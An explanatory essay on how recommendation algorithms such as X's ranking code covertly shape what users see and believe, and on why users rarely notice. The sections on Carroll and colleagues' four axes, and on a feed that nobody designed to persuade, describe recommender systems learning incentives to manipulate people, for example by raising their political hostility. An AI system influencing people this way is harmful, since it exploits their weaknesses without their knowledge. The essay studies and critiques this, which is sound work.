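# Covert influence from recommendation algorithms and why users do not notice it

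## What does a ranking system do, and what is covert influence?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user by predicting how the user will respond to them. Such systems choose and order the posts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X (formerly Twitter), the videos on YouTube, the products on Amazon and the profiles on Tinder. Operators use them because people publish far more than anyone can look at, so each person's feed has to leave out almost everything.

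A ranking system has covert influence when it affects what someone sees, believes, wants or does, and the person does not recognise the system as the source of that effect. This can happen even when every post is true and ordinary. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) lists which options the software selects, the order in which they appear, how the screen frames them, and any explanation that comes with them as channels of influence. It also notes that the line between helpful guidance and undue influence can be thin.

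### From publication to the screen

X has released large parts of its ranking code, first in 2023 and several times since, so outsiders can trace a reply most of the way to the screen of a stranger who opens the app an hour later. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) does this with the 2025 code, for a reply by an author who pays for a blue checkmark and a viewer who does not follow that author.

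The system first retrieves about 1,700 candidate posts from across the platform, some from accounts the viewer follows and some from strangers. The reply is among the posts from strangers, which the system merges from about 35 sources. X (2026) describes how one such search works in the notes to its code as of May. A neural network turns the viewer's past behaviour into a list of numbers, a second network does the same for every post, and the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's become candidates. Simple rules then remove some candidates. In the 2025 code, these rules remove duplicates, posts more than 48 hours old, and posts the viewer has already seen.

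Next, a model predicts how likely the viewer is to respond to each remaining post in each of several ways. X lists fifteen, among them liking, replying, reposting, clicking, watching a video, lingering on the post ("dwell") and following the author, but also pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. The model learns from records of behaviour, in effect estimating how people similar to this viewer reacted to similar posts. X's engineers say that they have removed every hand-engineered feature (a signal that a programmer picks out in advance as a mark of relevance) and most rules of thumb. Angry or political posts can therefore rise because people respond to them, even if no line of code refers to anger or politics.

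The system then combines the predictions into one number per post:

score(u, p) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(aᵢ | u, p)

Here u is the user who has opened the app, and p is one candidate post. Each aᵢ is one kind of action, such as a like (a₁) or a reply (a₂). P(aᵢ | u, p) is the model's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the chance that this user takes that action on seeing this post. The platform chooses the weight wᵢ, which sets how much a predicted action of that kind counts and is negative for actions such as blocking and reporting. The system multiplies each probability by its weight, and Σ means that it adds up the results. The score has no unit and is used only to compare posts.

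The order of posts depends heavily on the weight given to each kind of reaction. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026), a philosophical paper on recommenders, reproduces a simplified formula by Thorburn, Bengani and Stray in which a like counts 1, a comment 3 and a share 10. Suppose the model predicts that a user has a 20% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 1% chance of commenting on it and a 0.5% chance of sharing it. The photo scores 0.20 + 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.28. A quarrel about local politics, with chances of 8%, 6% and 3%, scores 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.30 = 0.56. The quarrel ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it.

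The same formula also has terms for quality, and takes away ten times the probability that a post is clickbait. If a classifier puts that probability at 3% for the quarrel, its score falls to 0.26 and the photo wins after all. Thorburn and colleagues insist that no real platform ranks by engagement alone, and engagement-based ranking is best understood as the core of a longer formula. (The weights that platforms have really used are a subject of their own.)

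After scoring posts, the system adjusts their scores, removes some posts and orders the rest. The default settings in the 2025 code multiply the score of the stranger's reply by 0.75 because it comes from outside the viewer's network, and by 0.75 again because it is a reply, which leaves 0.5625 of the original. If X has switched them on, further filters remove posts that its language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, gore, adult or violent. X also lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author so that nobody fills the whole feed. The remaining posts appear in order of score, with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow between them.

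Other platforms differ in the details. In the general description that Brown takes from Thorburn and colleagues, a platform first moderates content, then narrows it to about 500 candidates, scores them, and re-ranks the chosen items based on how they fit together.

### The chronological baseline

To tell what ranking changed, we need to compare the ranked feed with one that isn't ranked. The comparison is usually a chronological feed, which shows only posts from followed accounts, newest first. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* explains that people see X's ranked feed, For You, when they open the app. A separate Following tab has served as the chronological alternative.

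Unlike the ranked feed, the chronological feed does not score posts, and it also excludes posts from strangers. If people behave differently after switching feeds, the cause may be the order of the posts or the absence of strangers' posts, and comparing the two feeds cannot show which. A chronological feed is also not neutral in any deep sense, since an account that posts ten times a day takes up ten times as much space as one that posts once.

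The feed used as a baseline can also change. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (2026) cites a November 2025 report that X had begun to rank the Following feed by algorithm as well. A researcher who treats that feed as chronological after this date may be comparing two algorithmic rankings.

### What people do and what they say they want

Every probability in the formula is about behaviour, which is different from whether the user would ask for the result. Brown gives a good example. Someone scrolls past one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. This person may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The second video may also have been merely eye-catching, and the person may have no preference between the two, or think the second a waste of time and prefer the first, or think both a waste of time and want something else. The person may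 have watched it out of hatred, or not watched it at all because a spouse started talking. The log contains the same twelve seconds in all six cases, and a system that relies on the log will serve more videos like the second.

Brown ties this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between first-order desires (what we spontaneously want) and second-order desires (what we want to want). Clicks are at best evidence of first-order desires, while stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked, may reflect second-order desires.

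There is experimental evidence that people's behaviour can differ from what they want. In a 2022 study by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, reported by Brown, people could set limits on their phone use that were hard to override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept them into the final weeks. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. People would have had little reason to set these limits if they had already been using their phones exactly as much as they wanted.

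The stated preference is not necessarily the true one, though. Psychologists have found that some preferences form only when someone asks about them, as Brown concedes, so a survey does not simply record preferences people already had. The gap between behaviour and stated preference is a reason to look at both.

### Three things a user may fail to notice

A user can be uninformed about a ranked feed in three ways, and evidence about one is often poor evidence about the others.

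The user may not know that ranking exists. A user who doesn't know takes the feed for a plain list of what other people have posted, and may conclude that a friend whose posts don't appear has stopped posting.

Users may know that a platform ranks posts and still not notice when the ranking changes. Platforms adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out after the first release of the code. For example, the weights that X published in August 2026 cut the weight on a reply from 13.5 to 5.0, according to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026). Posts carry no label to mark such a change. Some changes are accidental. MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported in July that X had fixed a fault that may have put more posts from outside users' networks into their main feeds. A user could have seen the extra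 posts every day and attributed them to the public mood.

Finally, the user may not notice that the feed has changed their mood, their opinions, how long they stay, or what they want. This is the hardest of the three for users to detect, because they cannot compare themselves with who they would have been after a year with another feed. Knowing about ranking does not solve this problem and can even mislead people. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees a stream of posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She infers that she must be behaving like a conservative, becomes frightened, and sees less of her relatives. She may be getting the posts only because of the neighbourhood she lives in. Farah knows that software picks her posts and that they have affected her, but she is wrong about why she got them, so she draws a false conclusion about herself.

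Researchers do not agree on which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) observe that people may not know how a system decides, how its makers trained it, or that a system is operating at all, and they leave open which of these is essential. Under the definition given at the start, whether an influence is covert depends on whether the person traces its effect to the system. Not knowing about the ranking, or about a change in it, matters because it makes the effect harder to trace.

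### Hidden influence or careless influence?

Covert influence, so defined, accuses nobody. "Manipulation" usually does, and there is a long-running dispute about what it means.

The most prominent account of manipulation in writing on digital technology comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who hold that manipulation is hidden influence. In their full definition, as Carroll and colleagues quote it, a manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Influence is hidden when the target is not consciously aware of it and could not easily become aware of it by trying. If the target sees through the influence, it counts only as attempted manipulation.

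Their example, which Brown retells, is a leaked Facebook strategy document. It described how the company could work out from posts and pictures when young people felt "stressed", "defeated" or "useless", which would let it aim advertisements at them in those moments.

The view is attractive because it clearly separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Persuaders openly offer reasons and coercers openly make threats, while manipulators hide their influence. The view also describes what many people find disturbing about online influence in particular.

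Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, grants all this but argues that the view is false, because some manipulation is not hidden. In one of his cases, a father openly tries to make his adult daughter feel guilty by telling her that her parents will be sick with fear if she travels to New York, and she cancels the trip. In another, Marianne, a moderate Republican, believes that Twitter's algorithm favours posts that stir up emotion and loyalty to one's own side. She knows that the radicals she follows are trying to provoke her. She still comes away from each session with more resentment towards the media and the left, even though she notices what the ranking does to her.

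Klenk adds an argument that does not rely on intuitions about cases, since those can be disputed. If manipulation has to be hidden, then no manipulation took place whenever the target discovers the trick. Whether a car salesman acted manipulatively would then depend on the customer's alertness, or on luck, rather than on what the salesman did. Worse, a victim who could have seen through the trick would seem partly at fault for it, and policy would shift towards teaching the public to be watchful and away from restraining those who influence them. Defenders could avoid these results by defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence, but Susser and his co-authors explicitly reject that option.

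Klenk defines manipulation by carelessness rather than hiddenness. A person acts manipulatively if they aim to get someone to do, think or feel something by a certain method, and disregard whether that method reveals any reasons there may be to do so. The carelessness is about the choice of method, so a car salesman who sincerely believes that the customer has good reason to buy the car still manipulates if he would use the same pitch whether or not it revealed that reason.

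Klenk applies the test to app notifications. The app's makers manipulate users if they send notifications to raise engagement no matter what, but not if they send them to show users that there is a reason to look. Klenk's later *Rethinking Manipulation* replaces the word "careless" with "indifferent" because readers kept picturing someone lazy, when many manipulators plan with great care.

The obvious objection is that this definition of manipulation is far too broad, since it covers a great deal of ordinary selling and most of what parents say to toddlers. Klenk accepts that it covers these cases and denies that manipulation is always wrong. This position is consistent, but it means we need a separate argument to decide whether to object to a manipulative feed.

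### Four axes

Carroll and colleagues focus on systems that might manipulate without any designer wanting it. They separate four questions to ask about such a system, and do not settle on one definition of manipulation.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. It can have this incentive without ever acting on it, because it lacks the data or capacity. Intent, in their usage, means that the system's behaviour can be understood as reasoning or planning about how an action affects some objective. They stress that this is not a claim about minds, and that designers remain responsible for what they build. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. Harm, on one definition they discuss, means that the person would have been better off on balance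 if the system had not acted.

Their view of covertness is closer to Susser's than to Klenk's. They suggest that someone who knows of an influence and assents to it is being persuaded, and someone who knows of it and does not assent is being coerced, so manipulation must be influence the person does not know about. Marianne's case is hard to fit into this scheme. She knows of the influence and does not assent to it, but she could close the app, so she is not being coerced in the sense they take from the philosopher Allen Wood, in which coercion leaves a person only one acceptable choice.

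### A feed that nobody designed to persuade

Suppose that engineers train a model to predict clicks, replies and viewing time, and that managers choose weights that bring people back. One user tends to reply to angry political posts, so the feed shows more of them. Over a year, this user comes to dislike the other party more, although nobody at the company wanted this or knew of it.

For Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, the growing dislike may well result from hidden influence, but without intention it is not manipulation. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) likewise treats intention as central to their theory. The company did intend the extra hours on the app, however, and they fit the definition of manipulation if it got them by exploiting the user's weakness for outrage in a way the user could not easily have detected.

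The hours are more clearly manipulative on Klenk's account, because the company aims to keep people on the app and picks posts for that effect, regardless of whether they reveal reasons. This holds even if the company publishes its whole formula. But his definition also requires an aim, and nobody aimed at the dislike, so read literally it does not cover the change in attitude either. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, a post on a Cardiff University blog, takes a broader approach based on whether an influence is non-accidental. Under that approach, an effect that a system produces reliably could count as manipulation even if nobody wanted it.

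The answers on the four axes are mixed. An incentive exists if angrier users engage more. Intent is doubtful for a model that only predicts the user's next reaction to each post, and less doubtful for one that plans for months of use. Whether a recommender can learn to shift what people want is an open research question. Covertness is probably high. Harm depends on what the recommender is compared with, and Carroll and colleagues point out that "without the recommender" could mean a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. It also depends on whether the change was for the worse, and people with different politics may disagree about that.

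So in the case that matters most here, whether the influence counts as manipulation depends largely on intentions that outsiders cannot observe. Legislators have set their own criteria. Researchers can at least try to determine whether the feed changed the person, and whether the person knows it, without settling that dispute.

### How researchers measure an effect

Some studies measure only what a feed contains. For example, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares the shares of various kinds of content in a user's For You and Following feeds. This comparison can show what ranking puts in front of people, but not how the posts affect them.

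To measure the effect of a ranked feed, researchers randomly assign some people to it and others to a chronological feed. With enough participants, the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so any later difference too large to be chance comes from the feed. Comparing people who like ranked feeds with people who avoid them would not isolate this effect, because those groups already differ in age, interest in politics and much else.

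Researchers often measure political hostility with feeling thermometers, on which people rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100. Someone who gives their own party 80 and the other party 30 has a gap of 50 points, and this gap is a common measure of affective polarization.

Whether a change of two points is large depends on how much people differ to begin with. Researchers therefore divide the change by the standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of the measure across people. If the SD is 25 points, a two-point change is 0.08 SD. For a measure with a bell-shaped distribution, that change would move a person in the exact middle past about three in every hundred people.

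Some participants will leave the feed they were randomly assigned and switch their old one back on. Dropping them from the data is usually a mistake, because they may be the people who were most drawn to the ranked feed, and without them the groups are no longer alike. Analysts therefore compare everyone by assigned group, including those who switched. This keeps the comparison fair but makes the measured effect smaller. If the new feed changes people by four points and half of them leave it on the first day, the difference between the groups will be about two points.

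## Do people notice that ranking exists, changes or affects them?

Researchers have tested whether people know that software chooses the posts they see, whether they notice when a ranking favours one side, and whether they can tell how a selection has affected their judgement. Most of the direct evidence on awareness of ranking is old, and much of the rest comes from experiments on artificial websites.

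### Knowing that software chooses the posts

A decade ago, many daily Facebook users believed that it showed them everything their friends posted. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 users in and around Champaign, Illinois. Among other questions, they asked each person whether a public post that a friend had shared with all her friends would appear in their own News Feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) were sure that it would. When these people missed a friend's post, they blamed themselves for scrolling too fast or not visiting often enough.

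The researchers then built a program, FeedVis, to show participants what Facebook had left out. It displayed everything a person's friends had posted over up to a week beside the posts that Facebook had placed in the feed. The length of the full list astonished fifteen of the unaware participants. Eleven learned that they had been wrong about particular friends. Seven had thought that these friends never posted, and a few believed that friends had left Facebook. One participant had never seen a post by a certain acquaintance and had always assumed that they weren't close. The feed had changed what these people believed, and they attributed the change to their friends, which closely fits the definition of covert influence.

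Nineteen participants were dissatisfied or angry when they saw the missing posts, including some who had already known about the filter. For most, the anger faded. When participants were allowed to rearrange the results, they moved 43% of their friends into a different category (rarely, sometimes or mostly shown), but only 17% of a sample of posts between "shown" and "hidden". Many of the hidden posts were birthday greetings and other exchanges between friends that had nothing to do with the participants. Two to six months later, 24 of the 30 people who answered a follow-up email were at least as satisfied with the feed as before. One had quit Facebook because she felt it had lied to her.

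The 15 participants who already knew about the filter had mostly worked it out for themselves. Twelve had noticed that some friends appeared far more often than others, and seven reasoned that there was too much material for Facebook to show it all. Only three had heard about it from other people or the news. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group knew about the filter, probably because Facebook tells page managers how many people each post has reached. Years of membership and number of friends made no detectable difference to who knew, though a study of 40 people could easily miss a modest one.

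The 62.5% figure is not a reliable estimate for the present, or even for the United States as a whole in 2015. The participants lived in one area and were not a random sample. Even a random sample of 40 would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

Awareness has probably risen since, if only because apps such as X now put a ranked tab and a Following tab next to each other. But the recent polling measures preference rather than awareness. YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* reports that 46% of Americans prefer chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones, while among the heaviest users of social media 44% prefer algorithmic feeds and 38% chronological ones. Sky TG24's *Feed social* (August 2026), which appears to cover the same poll, adds that the preference for chronological order depends strongly on age. It also suggests that heavy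 users adapt to the algorithm and learn to like it. It could equally be that people who like algorithmic feeds spend more time on them.

We can't infer awareness from these figures, because a respondent can prefer one of two feeds a pollster describes without knowing which one they have been using. Nobody seems to have asked a large national sample anything like the Sarah question in 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how many people still mistake a ranked feed for a complete one.

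### Noticing a slant in the order

People who know that software has ranked a list may still not notice what the ranking favors. The main experiments on this use search results rather than feeds. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (Epstein and Robertson, 2015) reports five of them, with 4,556 participants in the United States and India. Participants said which of two candidates they would vote for, researched both on a mock search engine called Kadoodle, and then stated their choice again.

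According to Smithsonian Magazine, everyone who searched saw the same 30 web pages. In some groups one candidate dominated the top results, while other participants saw a mixed order for comparison. The American volunteers chose between candidates from Australia's 2010 election, about whom they were unlikely to have strong views. The Indian participants were undecided voters in their own country's 2014 election.

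Search results in a biased order shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. That percentage is the increase in the number of people who chose the favoured side. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) give the raw numbers for a later experiment on attitudes to artificial intelligence. Of 246 people who saw biased results, 124 chose the favoured side before searching and 155 afterwards. This is a 25% increase, but the favoured side's share rose only from 50% to 63%, a net gain of about one person in eight. That is still a large effect for at most 15 minutes with a search engine.

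In one of the original experiments, with more than 2,000 participants from all 50 American states, only 8.6% recognised the bias. According to WordDisk's *Search engine manipulation effect*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, the researchers could also hide the bias by placing a single result that favoured the other candidate third or fourth on the first page. Few or no participants then noticed the bias, and the ranking still had its effect. Presumably the one opposing result made the list look balanced.

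Noticing the bias did not protect the minority of people who did so. WordDisk reports that 45% of those aware of the bias moved towards the top-ranked candidate, compared with 36% of those unaware, and Epstein and Li confirm that people who noticed it shifted further on average. They suggest that people may trust computer output too much, but admit that the reason isn't clear.

People were not randomly assigned to notice the bias, so those who noticed it may have read more of the search results, which could explain both the noticing and the shift. The evidence therefore shows that people can notice a slant and still be influenced by it, but not that noticing it makes them easier to influence.

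In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning who received a warning. Their experiment had 3,600 participants in 39 countries and used the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Without a warning, biased rankings raised the number of votes for the favoured candidate by 39.0%, close to the 37.1% in the original experiment. A banner saying that the results favoured a named candidate reduced the increase to 22.1%. Adding a mark beside each result to show whom it favoured reduced it to 13.8%.

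Explicitly warning people about the slant reduced the effect by about two-thirds. Among people who received no warning, those who noticed the bias on their own again shifted more than those who did not.

In three experiments from 2016, Epstein and Li studied opinions instead of candidates and did not disguise the bias. They reported that the share of people who noticed it was typical of experiments with undisguised bias, except on fracking, where it was higher than usual.

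| Topic | Noticed the bias | Chose the favoured side, before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are people born gay, or do they choose to be? | 28.6% | 135, then 159 (of 252) | 17.8% |
| Is artificial intelligence useful or dangerous? | 38.2% | 124, then 155 (of 246) | 25.0% |
| Is fracking helpful or dangerous? | 50.3% | 136, then 178 (of 286) | 30.9% |

Opinions shifted most on the topic where the most people noticed the bias. Three topics are too few to establish a pattern, but if noticing the bias gave strong protection, opinions would probably have shifted least there.

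All these detection rates are rough. Epstein and Li asked participants whether anything about the experiment had bothered them, then looked for signs in the answers that they had detected bias. They didn't ask about bias directly because that would have suggested it. Someone who saw the slant but didn't mind it would count as not having noticed.

The effect has replicated well, though often in studies by the researchers who discovered it. Epstein is the first author of eight of the fifteen works that he and Li cite as partial or full replications. His group has also reported a larger effect with videos. In *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, ordering YouTube videos to favour one candidate raised the number of people who preferred that candidate by 51.5%.

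The setting is a bigger worry than the replications. Epstein and Li admitted only people who said they had no strong beliefs on the topic, gave them one search on one site, and measured their opinions immediately afterwards. They did not check whether the change lasted even a day. Outside the laboratory, people also hear from friends, television and rival campaigns, and there is no obvious reason why a real search engine would rank 30 pages in order from those most favourable to one side to those most favourable to the other. Epstein and Li reply that real exposure could have more effect because people search repeatedly, which is possible, but these experiments didn't test it.

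Epstein goes much further in ProMarket, arguing that Google has likely been determining the outcomes of more than a quarter of the world's national elections for several years. Experiments on Kadoodle can't show that Google's actual results favoured particular candidates, or that enough undecided voters saw them and voted differently as a result, and his claim needs evidence of both.

Participants in these experiments also had an easier task than users of a feed whose weights have changed. They had the whole slanted list in front of them and time set aside to study it. To notice a change in a feed, users would have to compare today's posts with last month's from memory and allow for events in between. Epstein's experiments do not measure how often users notice such changes.

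### Telling what a selection has done to one's own judgement

People readily say how social media affects them, though they have no direct way to check. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) surveyed 2,177 American adults in February and March and found that 35% thought social media had a positive effect on their own lives, 30% a negative effect, and 32% neither. Only 3% were not sure.

*Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence* (Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner, 2025) reports an experiment in which people learned categories by inspecting the features of example items. For some learners, a personalisation algorithm influenced what they saw. It kept a profile of each learner that listed the probability that they would look at each feature. These learners inspected features more selectively, formed inaccurate ideas of the categories,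 and were more confident in their answers than their accuracy justified.

For example, suppose a beginner is learning to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and tends to judge by cap colour. A recommendation system that relies on past behaviour shows the beginner more mushrooms that can be correctly judged that way. The beginner rarely checks the gills and sees few mushrooms whose colour is misleading, so there is little sign that the rule is wrong. In a real wood, the beginner then confidently picks the wrong mushroom.

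Bahg, Galdo and colleagues (2021), in *How personalization guides (or distorts) learning*, had earlier found the same overconfidence in computer simulations. Simulated learners that had learned from personalised material tended to be more confident than accurate when tested on a separate set of items, even if they were "well-intentioned". A skewed set of examples may be enough to produce the effect, which doesn't seem to require vanity or political loyalty.

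The experiment differs greatly from using a social media feed. The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms* stresses that the task involved no politics, emotion or real-world meaning. This makes the cause easier to isolate, but the experiment can't show how large the effect on real beliefs would be. Misplaced confidence is also different from failing to suspect the algorithm, but these learners had too little of the doubt that would prompt someone to look for what they had missed.

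Telling people that information has been selected for them can create some doubt. In *When Personalization Backfires*, Zhong and Deng showed 200 people identical reviews, described either as a summary of all reviews or as a selection filtered by preference. People who saw the "filtered" version were less confident in their decisions, apparently because they began to question whether the information was complete and what the system was doing. Since both groups saw the same reviews, the drop in confidence can't have come from a flaw that readers found in the selection, and they would presumably have been just as suspicious of a good one.

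### Steering by a theory of the algorithm

None of this makes users passive. Many of them form theories about how a ranking works and change their behaviour to steer it.

In *How Users Strategize to Influence Recommendation Algorithms*, Cen describes an experiment in which 750 people used a purpose-built music player. The researchers told some of them that the algorithm went by likes and dislikes, others that it went by how long they listened to each song, and the rest nothing. They also told half the participants that their behaviour would shape their own recommendations, and the other half that it would only feed into general data about preferences. Everyone heard the same songs and saw the same interface, apart from a few words.

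People behaved differently depending on what they believed. For instance, those who expected personal recommendations used the like and dislike buttons more. In a survey afterwards, many said they often do similar things on Spotify and TikTok. Cen's account, written for the company that recruited the participants, gives no effect sizes, so it shows that people strategise but not how much.

Strategising by users is another reason why a log of their behaviour can mislead. In Cen's example, a Spotify user skips a song they like to avoid getting too many similar ones. A system that relies on the log would treat the skip as a sign of dislike.

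Eslami and colleagues found similar habits on Facebook. One participant ignored certain people's posts to see fewer of them. In the follow-up, 21 of the 30 respondents said they had begun to manipulate what they saw. Some switched to the "Most Recent" setting or became choosier about what they liked, and others visited the pages of friends they wanted to see more of. These are self-reports, and the study had no control group, but they are consistent with Cen's experiment.

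People act on theories about ranking that can be badly wrong. Eslami and colleagues describe some teenagers who added product names to their posts because they believed Facebook favoured commercial keywords. Other users blocked new mothers for posting too many baby pictures, but the pictures filled the feed because other people liked them. Apps rarely give users enough feedback to discover these mistakes.

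Cen's participants were responding to what the researchers had told them. Everyone heard the same songs, so there was no difference in the selection to detect. People who steer their feeds clearly know that software ranks the posts, but that doesn't mean they can tell what the ranking has done to them. Someone who carefully limits what they like may still have no idea whether last month's posts made them angrier.

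## Why is the influence so hard to notice?

The simplest reason a feed's influence is hard to notice is that people can't compare themselves with who they would have been if they had seen other posts. The evidence for the several other reasons is uneven. Some of it comes from feeds or copies of feeds, but much of it comes from experiments with stockings and photographs of faces.

### The missing comparison feed

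A ranked feed doesn't show users the posts that scored too low to appear. A user who sees six posts about crime in one evening can't tell from the screen whether there was more crime that week or the platform had started giving replies more weight in its ranking.

Newspaper readers can notice a paper's editorial choices by comparing its front page with a rival's, because everyone who buys the paper gets the same page. Two people who compare their feeds learn much less about how posts are ranked. They follow different accounts and have clicked on different things, so their feeds would differ under almost any formula, and neither can tell how much of the difference comes from the ranking.

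FeedVis comes closest to testing this explanation. The program corrected Facebook users' mistakes about their friends by showing them the missing posts, but such a program can't show people what they would have come to think if they had read those posts all along.

Users cannot rely on memory to check whether their opinions have changed. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own views, believing they had freely chosen to. Their opinions moved towards the position they had argued. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion as their old one, while the control group remembered correctly. The experiment did not involve a feed, and the change came from the participants' own writing. But if people can lose track of an opinion they held a week ago, they are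 unlikely to notice one that changes gradually over a year of scrolling.

### Order without a message

A post's position contains no claim for a reader to question. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) used a copy of r/popular, Reddit's default page of trending posts for logged-out visitors, to test the effects of position.

In August 2025, 585 American Reddit users looked at screenshots of ten posts and had two minutes to pick one to three that they wanted to read more about. Each person did this with three sets of posts. Everyone who received a given set saw the same ten posts, but the researchers rotated the order, so a post that appeared first for some people appeared seventh for others.

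By Chan and colleagues' counts, people picked the first post in about 36% of viewings and the tenth in about 24%. In a model that allowed for differences between posts and between participants, the odds of selection (the chance of picking a post divided by the chance of not picking it) were about two-thirds higher in first place than in sixth to tenth. The odds were only 40% higher when a post's topic was one the participant had earlier ticked as an interest.

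Afterwards the researchers asked people how they had chosen and let them tick as many reasons as they liked. "Position" was on the list, so nobody had to think of it unprompted, but only 27 people (4.6%) ticked it, while 550 (94.0%) ticked the content of the post.

The 550 participants were not necessarily wrong. Someone who reads from the top and stops after finding three good posts has chosen them for their content. But position determined which posts people read carefully, and this is easy to overlook because it happened before they made a choice. Participants also couldn't have noticed the effect from what they saw, because each saw a given post in only one place, and the pattern appears only when comparing groups who saw it in different places.

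Participants also rated posts for personal relevance, quality and whether they seemed exaggerated or misleading. Position had no detectable effect on these ratings, although order had changed people's opinions in the search experiments. Chan and colleagues suggest that people may have judged each post on its merits because the ten posts were about very different things and a pop-up window covered the rest of the feed during rating. They also suggest that the top ten may have been too short a range. People spent a median of 55 seconds on each set, and the difference between first and fiftieth place in a real feed could matter more.

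This is the best evidence that people don't notice a ranking effect on a social feed, though it comes from still images of 50 posts. It isolates the effect of order and does not test personalisation.

### Reasons that people did not observe

Older research suggests that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and instead work out a likely cause. This may explain why so few people mentioned position, even with the word in front of them.

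In the best-known example, Nisbett and Wilson set out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, yet nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it. A similar study with four different nightgowns and 378 people also found that people favoured the one on the right.

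Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by consulting a theory of what would plausibly cause it. A fine knit is a plausible reason to prefer a pair of stockings, while being placed on the right is not. When the real cause is both conspicuous and plausible, people name it correctly, but they still rely on such a theory. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson note that people who had only read a description of an experiment predicted much the same causes as its participants reported.

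The theory also implies that people will sometimes report influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings, but 55% of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one. Users' complaints about feeds therefore deserve caution too. "The algorithm put me in a bad mood" is now a familiar and plausible explanation that people may give whether or not it is true.

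Nisbett and Wilson admit that they deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that people may have been right to name some other cause as more important. A later philosophical article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), argues that the stocking study shows less about introspection than many readers think, because researchers have confused the process of deciding, which a person may well observe, with the psychological causes of that process. This defence of introspection helps little with feeds, because a user could observe every step of deciding to tap on a video and still not find the ranking among them.

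Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

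People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everything they said afterwards, they noticed no more than 26%. They did not notice more swaps when the two faces looked less alike. Independent raters judged the explanations for swapped faces to be as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real choices, and some people cited features that only the wrong face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

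Something similar happens with text on a screen. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI-written answers, then on some trials showed them the rejected answer under a heading that marked it as their choice. Participants failed to report 91% of the 200 swaps.

Researchers now dispute whether these people miss the swap or notice it and stay quiet out of politeness. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers repeated the experiment with 64 people while measuring their pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person said anything, and the researchers conclude that people often notice the swap and keep quiet. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed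 less reliable. Some of Wu's results also suggest that people notice more than they report, since nine people who had not objected to any swap described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

However, The Psychologist reports Johansson as saying that interviews with his participants had confirmed that the effect was real and not a result of people being afraid to speak up. The pupil experiment also has little data on the most important trials, the swaps that people reported neither at the time nor later. In the first of its two parts, only 11 people contributed such trials. A person's pupils may also react to something the person never consciously notices. Still, the 13% figure probably understates how much people notice.

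Choice blindness is often cited in discussions of feeds, but it fits them loosely. A ranking system changes the set of options before a person chooses, as the shop's stocking display did, whereas the card trick swaps the chosen item afterwards. The stocking display is therefore the closer parallel. The card trick does show that the fluency and sincerity of a person's explanation for a choice are weak evidence that the explanation is true.

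### Other people's weakness

People tend to think that the media influence others more than themselves, a tendency that communication researchers call the third-person effect. Psychologists have a related term, the bias blind spot, for seeing biases in other people's judgement more readily than in one's own.

*Only other people post food photos on Facebook* reports on interviews with 17 people and a later survey of 140 Facebook users. Those surveyed thought they posted undesirable things, such as too many pictures of meals, less often than others did. They also tended to think that content on the site, including news and advertisements, affected others more than it affected them.

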